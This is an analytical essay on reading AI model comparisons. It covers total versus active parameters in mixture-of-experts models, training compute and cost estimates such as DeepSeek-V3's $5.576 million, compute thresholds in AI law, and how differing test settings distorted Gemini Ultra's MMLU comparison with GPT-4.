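Four months after the Wu Dao launch, Alibaba described its 10-trillion-parameter version of M6, almost six times the advertised size of Wu Dao 2.0. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *M6-10T*, put nearly all of those parameters in the experts. The model has 48 layers with 10,240 experts in each, and an expert has two grids of 1,024 by 9,984 parameters:

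2 × 1,024 × 9,984 × 10,240 × 48 ≈ 10.05 trillion

The way the team trained the model shows how easily a parameter total can grow. In the first stage, all 48 layers shared a single set of parameters, so there were only about 0.2 trillion to train. The team then gave each layer its own copy of that set and continued training, which let the copies diverge. Lin and colleagues point out that the copying itself raised the parameter count 48-fold without changing the model's output.

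The paper also reports that each training step took about 14 seconds in the first stage and 180 in the second. At those speeds, 15,000 steps fit into the ten days of training only if roughly 11,000 of them came before the copying. So the model had fewer than 10 trillion parameters for about three quarters of its training steps.

M6-10T had about 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but, by Ding and Xiao's figure, used only about 1/57 as much training compute (5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, compared with about 3.15 × 10^23 for GPT-3).

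The 5.5 × 10^21 figure is worth checking against the hardware, 512 Nvidia V100 chips. A V100 can do at most about 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that developers use for training, and ten days is 864,000 seconds:

512 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 864,000 ≈ 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This upper limit is ten times Ding and Xiao's figure. Their figure would be right if the chips averaged a tenth of their top speed, which is possible because the second stage spent much of its time moving parameters in and out of ordinary computer memory. But it could also be a mistake, because the same table gives the same figure, 5.5 × 10^21, for M6-T, an earlier Alibaba model with a tenth of the parameters and a different training run. The ratio of 57 is therefore uncertain, but GPT-3 would still have had 5.7 times the compute even if every chip had run at full speed for the whole ten days.

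Lin and colleagues presented M6-10T as an advance in training efficiency. They showed that it predicted text better than M6-T after the same number of training examples, but left open whether it would be better at useful tasks. An observer who ranked M6-10T by its total parameter count would have placed it far ahead of GPT-3, even though it came from a ten-day engineering experiment.

BaGuaLu, from a group of Chinese institutions including BAAI, raised the parameter count again in April 2022. Ding and Xiao report in a table that the group trained 14.5 trillion parameters on a Sunway supercomputer and that the system was "able to train up to" 174 trillion. Elsewhere in the same report, they give 174 trillion as the size of a model the group actually trained. The smaller number is about 83 times GPT-3's size and the larger about 1,000 times, so mistaking the system's capacity for the size of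 the trained model inflates the comparison twelvefold. Ding and Xiao list no training compute for BaGuaLu, so neither number supports a guess about its capability.

### What the active count leaves out

The active parameter count is the right one for estimating training compute, as *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) confirms. But capability does not follow the same number, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro is not equivalent to a 49-billion-parameter dense model. The experts that are not used for one token are used for others, and together they can store more than a dense model of the active size.

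While designing *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team measured the benefit in small-scale experiments that kept the number of experts used per token at eight and varied the number available. Models with more experts available consistently reached lower loss for the same compute. Compared with a model that had 48 times as many experts as it used per token, a model with 8 times as many needed 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same loss, one with 16 times as many needed 1.39 times as much, and one with 32 times as many needed 1.15 times as much. Each doubling, from 8 to 16 and from 16 to 32, therefore lowered loss about as much as 21% more compute would.

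K2 follows the design of DeepSeek-V3, which has 256 routed experts per layer and uses eight, a ratio of 32. K2 also uses eight but has 384, a ratio of 48. Its total parameter count is 55% larger, which made it a trillion-parameter model and gave it a more impressive headline figure. If the small experiments carry over, the extra experts improved the model about as much as 15% more compute would have.

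The active count would not reflect this gain. The South Korean government's program to develop national AI models provides another example. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 519 billion total and 33 billion active parameters. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its successor, which increases the routed experts per layer from 192 to 256, bringing the total to 688 billion parameters while the active count remains 33 billion.

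Researchers have fitted formulas to describe how the two counts work together. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) extends Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for dense models:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ N^γ)

Here N is the *total* parameter count, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the sparsity, which is higher when a smaller share of the model is used for each token. The other letters are fitted constants. The first three terms have the same roles as in the dense formula. The fourth and fifth are penalties for sparsity, but only the fifth shrinks as the model grows. When fitted to smaller models, the formula predicted the loss of larger ones with an error under half a percent.

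According to the formula, a sparser model with the same total does worse because it uses fewer parameters on each token. But it takes less compute to train, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a model with a larger total. At every budget in the study, as sparsity increased, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active ones, and a lower loss. Sparsity can therefore look good or bad depending on whether researchers hold total parameters or training compute constant, which explains why papers on the subject sometimes seem to contradict each other.

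A model's total parameter count might predict its pretraining loss better than its active parameter count does, at least among models built and trained the same way. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), total parameters together with sparsity explained 98.3% of the variation in loss, compared with 94.4% for active parameters together with sparsity. A formula combining total and active parameters explained 98.8%, but the two counts overlap so much as predictors that the fit can't reliably separate their effects.

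Lower loss does not always bring better performance, though. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) added experts while keeping the rest of the design fixed. Pretraining loss kept falling, and performance improved on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding experts past a certain point made the models worse, and the best result was better for models with more active parameters. Active parameters had no such effect on HellaSwag or the trivia test TriviaQA. This suggests that total parameters mostly help a model remember and active parameters help it reason. DeepSeek's V4 models show a similar pattern. DeepSeek attributes V4-Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller size, and reports that it performs comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning when it can use more tokens for thinking.

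Many of these experiments used small models. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) proposes a formula based on five features of a model, including how many experts process each token and what proportion of them are shared, but tests it only up to 9 billion total parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is almost 180 times as large. The same paper puts the best number of active experts at around seven. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses seven, counting the shared one, but Kimi K3 uses 16 routed experts plus shared ones, so Moonshot evidently reached a different conclusion for a model of that size.

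### Recent models side by side

A popular rule of thumb combines the two counts by taking the square root of their product:

effective size ≈ √(total × active)

The result is supposed to be the size of an equally capable dense model. For a dense model the two counts are equal, so the rule returns its actual size. The table shows the result for five recent MoE models, and their training compute where the developer has published the token count.

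| Model | Total | Active | √(total × active) | Training tokens | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 158 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 184 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 61 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 280 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
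| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 538 billion | Undisclosed | Unknown |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 make a good first test because the total and the active count rank them differently. The rule puts K2 about 17% ahead. In the Kimi Team's own tests, K2 beat an updated DeepSeek-V3 by 75.1 to 68.4 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and by 53.7 to 46.9 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. These results favor the rule over the active count, but they are weak support for it because K2 also had a different optimizer, data and post-training, and ranking by the total alone would have given the same order.

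The rule fails for DeepSeek's V4-Flash. By the rule, V4-Flash is less than half the size of V3.2, a later model with the same total and active counts as V3. Yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (68.3 to 65.5). It was even slightly ahead on the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, where a larger total ought to help most. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training methods, none of which the rule includes. The mismatch between the rule and the results was larger for DeepSeek's next model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a base model that uses at most 16 billion parameters per token and performs on a par with V4-Pro's, which uses 49 billion.

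Comparisons across companies can be even more misleading. The rule gives GLM-5.2 an effective size of about 174 billion parameters, more than six times the size of the dense Qwen 3.8 27B, but Qwen nearly matched it on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

The rule itself is also flawed. It gives the same effective size to a dense model of 100 billion parameters and an MoE model with 1 trillion total and 10 billion active. But the dense model does ten times the arithmetic on each token, and the MoE model has ten times the room for facts. If reasoning depends more on active parameters and memory more on the total, the two models would have quite different strengths, and no single effective size could describe both. The rule may be acceptable for a rough comparison of models from the same developer and the same year, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how far apart two countries or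 companies are in AI capability.

The compute column is a better basis for comparison than the totals, and the two often disagree. An observer comparing totals would see two similar increases, from V3 to K2 and from K2 to V4-Pro, each to about one and a half times the previous model's total. But K2's pretraining took about 8% less compute than V3's, and DeepSeek then used more than three times as much compute to train V4-Pro as K2 had taken, because V4-Pro has one and a half times as many active parameters and more than twice as many training tokens.

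These compute figures are approximations, because 6ND leaves out arithmetic that can be substantial on long texts. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2, despite having more active parameters, because DeepSeek redesigned its attention. Raschka also warns against inferring speed from the active parameter count. Experts are usually spread across many chips, and sending tokens between them can offset part of the time saved by skipping arithmetic.

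Outsiders can't calculate Kimi K3's pretraining compute, because NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists the size of its text training data as undisclosed. With 104 billion active parameters, every trillion training tokens adds about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If Moonshot used as many tokens as it did for K2, K3's pretraining compute was about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as V4-Pro's. If it used as many as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, K3's compute was about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than double.

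## Reading training compute and training cost

Training compute is a better guide to capability than a parameter count. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that compute explained only about a third of the differences in test scores among all the models they studied, but 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

### Compute and scores in 809 models

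The study covers 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues calculated each model's training compute C as 6ND, then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

Here y is the share of questions a model answers correctly, adjusted for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which has no upper limit and so suits scores that flatten out as they approach 100%. The period term is the same for all models within each of three periods and captures progress shared across the field. The developer term captures a company's consistent advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The residual is the part of a model's log-odds that the other terms don't explain.

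The fitted slope β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79 ≈ 2.2, which would take a model from 50% to 69%. Dividing any other term by β gives the equivalent change in compute, as a power of ten. The period term is 0.69 higher for the last period than for the first. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to reach the same score.

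The team estimated each factor's contribution by adding the factors to the equation in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved the fit (a Shapley decomposition). Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores. Developer and period together account for about 21%, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models.

For the frontier, they broke the scores of the best models from the first and last periods into the terms of the equation. Compute accounted for 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, from the first period, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from the last.

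The 32% and the 88% are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of one another. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 of them derive from 211 base models. Two versions of the same base model have almost the same training compute, so compute can't explain why one scores higher. Even with compute, developer and period accounted for, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets as much from its compute as one at the 10th percentile would get from 41 times as much. By the fitted slope, this gap corresponds to 1.3 in log-odds, the difference between scoring 40% and 70%.

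Compute grew far more than that at the frontier. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B, which by itself would have raised the log-odds by 2.9, more than the total improvement of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3, but the model-specific term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

An outsider usually has to compare two current models whose compute differs by a factor of much less than 5,000. Suppose differences in efficiency follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Then a model with ten times the compute of another from the same developer and period would score higher about 87% of the time. With three times the compute, it would score higher about 70% of the time. Models from different companies would be harder to rank, since the companies also differ in efficiency.

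### Problems with the compute data

Most of these results rest on one benchmark. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, compute was still the dominant factor at the frontier (73 to 75%), but the 41-fold spread in efficiency grew to 186-fold. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on how much compute those models use to answer. With the ten excluded models added, progress at the frontier depended less on scale. Reasoning models now lead the field, so the 80 to 90% figure describes an earlier generation of models.

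For 16 closed models, the team used training compute estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, including 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5's true figure were a tenth of that, compute would still account for most of the improvement, but its contribution would be about 2.1 instead of 2.9.

The team reran the analysis without those estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period, and reported that scale still dominated. But they list V3's compute as 10^25.8 FLOP. The formula 6ND gives that result only with all of V3's 671 billion parameters. With the 37 billion active parameters, it gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, one eighteenth as much. At the lower figure, compute would explain about 0.5 of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to V3, and better methods would explain the rest. The conclusion that compute drives the frontier therefore depends heavily on the unconfirmed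 figure for GPT-4.5.

The same mistake may explain why the study rates DeepSeek as less efficient than Meta. Its fitted terms make DeepSeek 2.3 times and Meta 4.8 times as efficient as small developers, which is hard to reconcile with a direct comparison of the two companies' largest models from 2024.

### What a compute figure leaves out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the base models of V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which DeepSeek tested under the same settings. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives each model's training time in GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour).

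| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.79 million |
| MMLU | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| MATH | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| TriviaQA | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| Natural Questions | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| RACE-h | 56.8 | 51.3 |

Llama's training took over 11 times as much compute as V3's, yet V3 clearly beat it in mathematics and on MMLU-Pro and roughly matched it on trivia. Llama was better at reading comprehension and very slightly better at predicting text. DeepSeek had an interest in the result, but a small bias in testing wouldn't hide the advantage expected from 11 times the compute.

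Better methods explain much of this. Epoch AI made the same comparison with the smaller Llama 3 70B, which took about twice V3's compute and did significantly worse. It attributed the gap to improvements in architecture that the Llama models lacked. Such improvements accumulate across the field, so an old model and a new one trained with the same compute are not equally capable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that the compute needed for a given capability was falling about fourfold a year (*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*). The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues measured averages about 3.5-fold a year, though their estimates put all of it before the middle of 2024.

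Reinforcement learning adds little to the compute figure when a developer first applies it, and can add a lot to capability. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it made by giving V3 more of this training. DeepSeek didn't publish the compute, so Epoch AI reconstructed the main stage from R1's paper and DeepSeek's earlier work. It assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 attempts per question, at about 4,000 tokens per attempt. Each token costs about eight operations per active parameter, four to generate it and four to learn from it:

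8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The number of questions per step is uncertain, so the true figure could be half that. Even the full amount is less than a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. By the slope Mertens and colleagues found, that much extra compute would raise a score of 50% by about one and a half points. But R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, with o1 scoring higher on six of the 11 benchmarks DeepSeek reported for both. Amodei explained that this kind of training was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and that companies were already working to raise spending to hundreds of millions.

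The training compute counted for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher model. V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, partly because DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to write the worked examples for reasoning. Those hours don't include training the R1 model.

The figure also omits inference compute, which is the compute a model uses when it answers. A developer can get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and choosing among them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough correction, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. This is sensible, but to apply it outsiders would need to know how much compute went into each published score, and developers seldom report that.

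### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

A cost figure has these same omissions and others. DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context window | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

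DeepSeek stated below this calculation that it excluded "costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data." (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design to see how much it matters.) The calculation also omits staff and data costs. The price is hypothetical because, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out, DeepSeek did not rent its servers.

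The reported GPU-hours are credible. V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP over 55 days on 2,048 chips implies that the chips averaged about 23% of their top speed, which Epoch AI considered unimpressive. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated the cost, and thought the better question was why the run had been so expensive. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas and reached a similar figure of about 2.5 million GPU-hours. But at the computing price it assumed, the run would have cost $2.9 million, so the choice of price alone can nearly halve the headline cost.

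### The reaction in January 2025

The stock market reacted to the figure about a month after it became public. R1 came out on January 20, 2025, and on Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company ever, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Meyer (2025) put the day's loss across US stocks at over $1 trillion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* attributes the selling to fear that if a Chinese newcomer could match Silicon Valley with mostly less advanced chips, Nvidia and the whole American AI industry might be overvalued. Prices partly recovered later that week.

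Some coverage combined the $6 million cost of DeepSeek's V3 with the performance of R1, the model that matched o1. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, wrote that DeepSeek had developed its new model for under $6 million, 3 to 5% of the reported cost of o1, and that "its model" matched or exceeded o1 on several benchmarks.

Politicians responded within a day. According to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025), President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry and hoped the United States could find the same solution instead of "spending billions and billions". His comparison set the cost of one training run against American companies' spending on data centers. Senator Mike Rounds told Bloomberg Government that the country was "on the right track" but had to stay ahead. By January 29, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the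 limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) was arguing that export controls might be speeding up China's progress. According to Singer and Sheehan's *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), R1 gave China's leaders new confidence, and they invited leading AI developers to high-level Communist Party meetings.

### Rival estimates and replies

On January 31, 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, shared about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. The firm called the $6 million figure "wrong" and compared it to passing off the cost of one item on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

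Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure for the cost of the V3 run but disputed what people were comparing it with. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "a few $10M's", so V3's run was cheaper by a factor of perhaps four to seven, far less than a hundred. He also argued that most of this saving was ordinary progress. If costs fell fourfold each year, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost about a quarter as much a year later. V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, and he valued that difference at another factor of two, so a run costing an eighth as much would have been on trend.

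| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | GPU time for V3's final run | DeepSeek |
| About $1 million | Further GPU time to turn V3 into R1 | Epoch AI, estimate |
| "A few $10M's" | Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amodei |
| Over $500 million | DeepSeek's investment in GPUs | Patel and colleagues, estimate |
| About $1.6 billion | Buying DeepSeek's servers | Patel and colleagues, estimate |
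| $944 million | Operating them | Patel and colleagues, estimate |

These amounts don't contradict one another, because they measure different things. Dividing $1.6 billion by $5.576 million shows only that a company's hardware costs a few hundred times as much as two months' use of a small part of it. The $1.6 billion isn't the cost of V3, because the same servers also handled trading, other research and users' requests. A fair comparison is between two runs or between two companies' spending. Amodei had reasons to play DeepSeek down, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls. But DeepSeek had already drawn his main distinction, between the cost of a run and the cost of research, in its own report.

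### The $4.6 million for Kimi K2 Thinking

The same thing happened ten months later with a less reliable cost figure. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, on November 6, 2025, and an unnamed source told CNBC that it had cost $4.6 million to train. SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot launches open-source ‘Kimi K2 Thinking’ AI with a trillion parameters* (2025) compared this with the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend to "develop and train" their models. The article also gave R1's size as 673 million parameters, about a thousandth of the real number, and treated K2's trillion parameters as evidence of growing efficiency.

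Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, wrote within days that the figure was "not an official number" and that the true cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments were a major part of it (Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

Kimi K2's pretraining took about 8% less compute than DeepSeek V3's, so at DeepSeek's efficiency and price it would have cost about $4.9 million. The $4.6 million figure is therefore plausible for K2's pretraining alone, but then it would not cover the reinforcement learning that made K2 a reasoning model.

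The United Nations University article *The Agent Has Landed* acknowledged that DeepSeek's cost figure was unverified but concluded that it "proves that algorithmic efficiency can supplant brute-force capital." It compared that figure with, among others, an estimate of $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. At $2 an hour, Llama's 30.84 million GPU-hours come to $62 million. Llama's chips were better than DeepSeek's and would rent for more, but much of the apparent cost gap between the American and Chinese models still comes from different accounting.

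### Size and compute in the law

Regulators need to decide which models to scrutinize before they know what those models can do, and several use training compute to do so. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII, which start with the number of parameters and include compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The annex does not distinguish total from active parameters, so Kimi K2 could count as having 1 trillion parameters (total) or 32 billion (active).

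California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold for its reporting requirement until the Trump administration revoked the order.

Compute has practical advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so a threshold can trigger an audit before the model exists, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. Only a few companies can afford runs above the threshold, and developers below it avoid the paperwork. Tests for dangerous capabilities can miss dangers nobody anticipated, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute as the trigger and would use tests to adjust it. *The California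 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any threshold as a compromise between what policymakers care about and what they can measure. If Mertens and colleagues are right about the frontier, compute is also a reasonable way to predict which runs will advance it.

The objections to a fixed compute threshold mostly concern changes in the field. The compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, below the threshold. At Amodei's figure of a fourfold improvement each year, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^23 two years later. The Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new law, but raising or lowering it would fix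 only one of these problems. Regulators also rely on the figures that developers report and have no independent technical means of checking them.

The models already discussed show how poorly a compute threshold can sort models by capability. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the EU threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, the better model on most tests, used a third of it. The 6ND formula puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% under the EU threshold, and computation the formula leaves out could easily put it over. Kimi K3, one of the strongest models of mid-2026, would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens, ten times as many as K2, to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in pretraining. It therefore probably falls outside the law's definition, unless Moonshot used several times as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

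Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code in September 2026 and found that none attaches any obligation to the compute models use to answer requests. A developer can therefore stay under a training threshold and make up some of the difference in capability by letting the model run longer on each request. Ansari would keep the thresholds as a first screen and add controls on how companies run their models. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, say that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". In their scheme, high compute is enough to put a model under stricter rules, but low compute cannot exempt a model that does well on benchmarks or shows dangerous capabilities in testing. That seems the right way to use compute, given how much models with similar compute differ.

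## Reading a benchmark table

A benchmark score measures what a model did on a set of tasks, so it is closer to capability than a parameter count or a compute figure. Most of the trouble lies in the comparisons. A launch table sets a new model's scores beside its rivals', and the testers may have obtained them in quite different ways. A reader can check for this in the following order:

1. Did every model have the same test settings?
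2. Is the model in the table the one that people can use?
3. Who chose the benchmarks?
4. Could the models have trained on the questions?
5. How large is the uncertainty?

Settings come first because they can change which model wins even when every number in the table is accurate.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

Google's December 2023 launch post, *Introducing Gemini*, reported that Gemini Ultra, the company's largest new model, scored 90.0% on MMLU, and called it the first model to outperform human experts on that test. A chart on Google's website compared this score with 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model. Google noted in a footnote that "evaluations of previous SOTA [state-of-the-art] models use different prompting techniques."

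GPT-4 scored 86.4% by giving one answer to each question after a prompt with five worked examples, whereas Gemini Ultra reasoned through each question 32 times and Google combined the results. The technical report *Gemini* (2023) gives both models' scores under both settings.

| Setting | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 ahead by 2.7 points |
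| 32 chains of reasoning, combined | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini ahead by 2.75 points |

The headline lead of 3.6 points comes from comparing Gemini's score in the second row with GPT-4's in the first. When the settings match, Gemini leads in one row and GPT-4 in the other. With five examples, Gemini Ultra also scored about six points below the human experts it had supposedly overtaken.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, defended the launch by pointing to the technical report, which compares the models under the same settings and still shows Gemini ahead when both use 32 chains (described in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?*). He was right about the report, but far more people saw the chart, and its footnote omitted the fact that Gemini fell behind under the simpler setting. The launch also drew complaints about a staged demonstration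 video, which made people less willing to treat the chart as an innocent mistake.

### The routing rule

Google combined the 32 chains with a rule that works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 separate chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer.
2. If enough of the chains agree, their shared answer counts.
3. If they don't, Google ignores all 32 and uses the answer the model gives directly, without reasoning.

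Google chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of practice questions, as is proper. Most of the benefit came from step 3. In an appendix to *Gemini*, Ultra scores 84.0% when it answers directly, 85.0% when it always uses the most common of its 32 answers, and 90.0% with the full rule.

The rule differs from direct answering only on questions where the chains agreed, so reasoning on those questions raised the total score by 6 points. It differs from plain voting only where the chains disagreed, so using direct answers there raised the total by 5 points over voting, or about 700 of MMLU's 14,042 questions. Reasoning helped Ultra a lot on some questions and hurt it nearly as much on others, and the rule kept the gains while avoiding most of the losses.

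When Gemini's chains of thought disagreed, as they presumably did most often on difficult questions, the method used the model's first impression. Google's launch post, however, had described the method as letting Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions" instead of using its first impression.

GPT-4 gained from plain voting, and the routing added nothing further. Testing both models under the same rule was therefore fairer than the headline comparison, but it still meant testing GPT-4 with a procedure that Google had developed for its own model.

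### Why voting raises a score

Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly in 60% of its attempts. If a tester samples 33 independent attempts and takes the majority answer, the result is correct whenever at least 17 attempts are:

P = Σ C(33, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(33 − k), summed over k from 17 to 33 ≈ 0.88

Here C(33, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts are correct. (An odd number of votes avoids ties.) Voting has raised accuracy on this question from 60% to 88%, although the model hasn't changed.

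Voting has the opposite effect on a question that the model answers correctly in only 40% of attempts. If the wrong attempts all agree, the correct answer wins the vote 12% of the time. If the wrong attempts are spread over several options, the correct answer can still win with well under half the votes.

How much voting changes a benchmark score depends on the mix of questions. If the model has a 60% chance of answering four fifths of the questions correctly and a 40% chance on the rest, and its wrong attempts agree, voting raises the score from 56% to about 73%. With equal numbers of each kind, the score is 50% with or without voting. A voting score is therefore a poor guide to what someone who asks once will get, and a reader can't convert one into the other without knowing how the model's accuracy varies between questions.

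### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, responded the following week by raising GPT-4's score with a more elaborate procedure. It used Medprompt, which its researchers had developed for medical exam questions and which samples several answers to each question and combines them. *Steering at the Frontier* reports that GPT-4 scored 89.1% on MMLU with five samples per question and 89.56% with twenty. An extended version, Medprompt+, added simpler prompts and a rule for choosing among all the results, based partly on GPT-4's confidence in each answer. With Medprompt+, GPT-4 scored 90.10%, beating the previous record by 0.06 points, or about eight questions.

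Medprompt+ needed confidence values that were not then available to the public, so ordinary customers could not have reproduced the result. Microsoft also had no access to Gemini Ultra, so it couldn't know what that model would score with the same prompting, as Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* objected. The article makes the same complaint about Google, but less fairly, because Google could run GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid service and did so for the 87.29% figure.

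The two companies' figures for GPT-4 on one benchmark range from 86.4% to 90.10%, a wider spread than the gap Google had advertised.

### The Carnegie Mellon retest

No outsider could test Gemini Ultra that December because Google had released only the smaller models. In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the mid-sized model, Gemini Pro, against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, ran every model with the same prompts and published the code.

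| Test | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples (in Google's table) | 71.8 | 70 |
| MMLU, five examples (retest) | 65.22 | 67.75 |
| MMLU, step-by-step reasoning (retest) | 62.09 | 70.07 |
| Translation, unblocked only (retest) | 53.31 | 52.43 |
| Translation, all (retest) | 21.68 | 40.00 |

The retest reversed the MMLU ranking Google had reported. Google also published a score of 79.13% for Gemini Pro, based on eight chains of reasoning, which would have made the model's lead in Google's own table look much bigger.

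Identical prompts don't remove every bias. Akter and colleagues attribute their lower scores to the models' sensitivity to prompts. Under the five-example setting, they took the first character of each response as the answer and counted anything in another format as wrong, even if it contained the right answer. Gemini Pro also chose option D unusually often, which may mean that Google had trained it little on multiple-choice questions. This is a weakness on a multiple-choice test but may matter little elsewhere.

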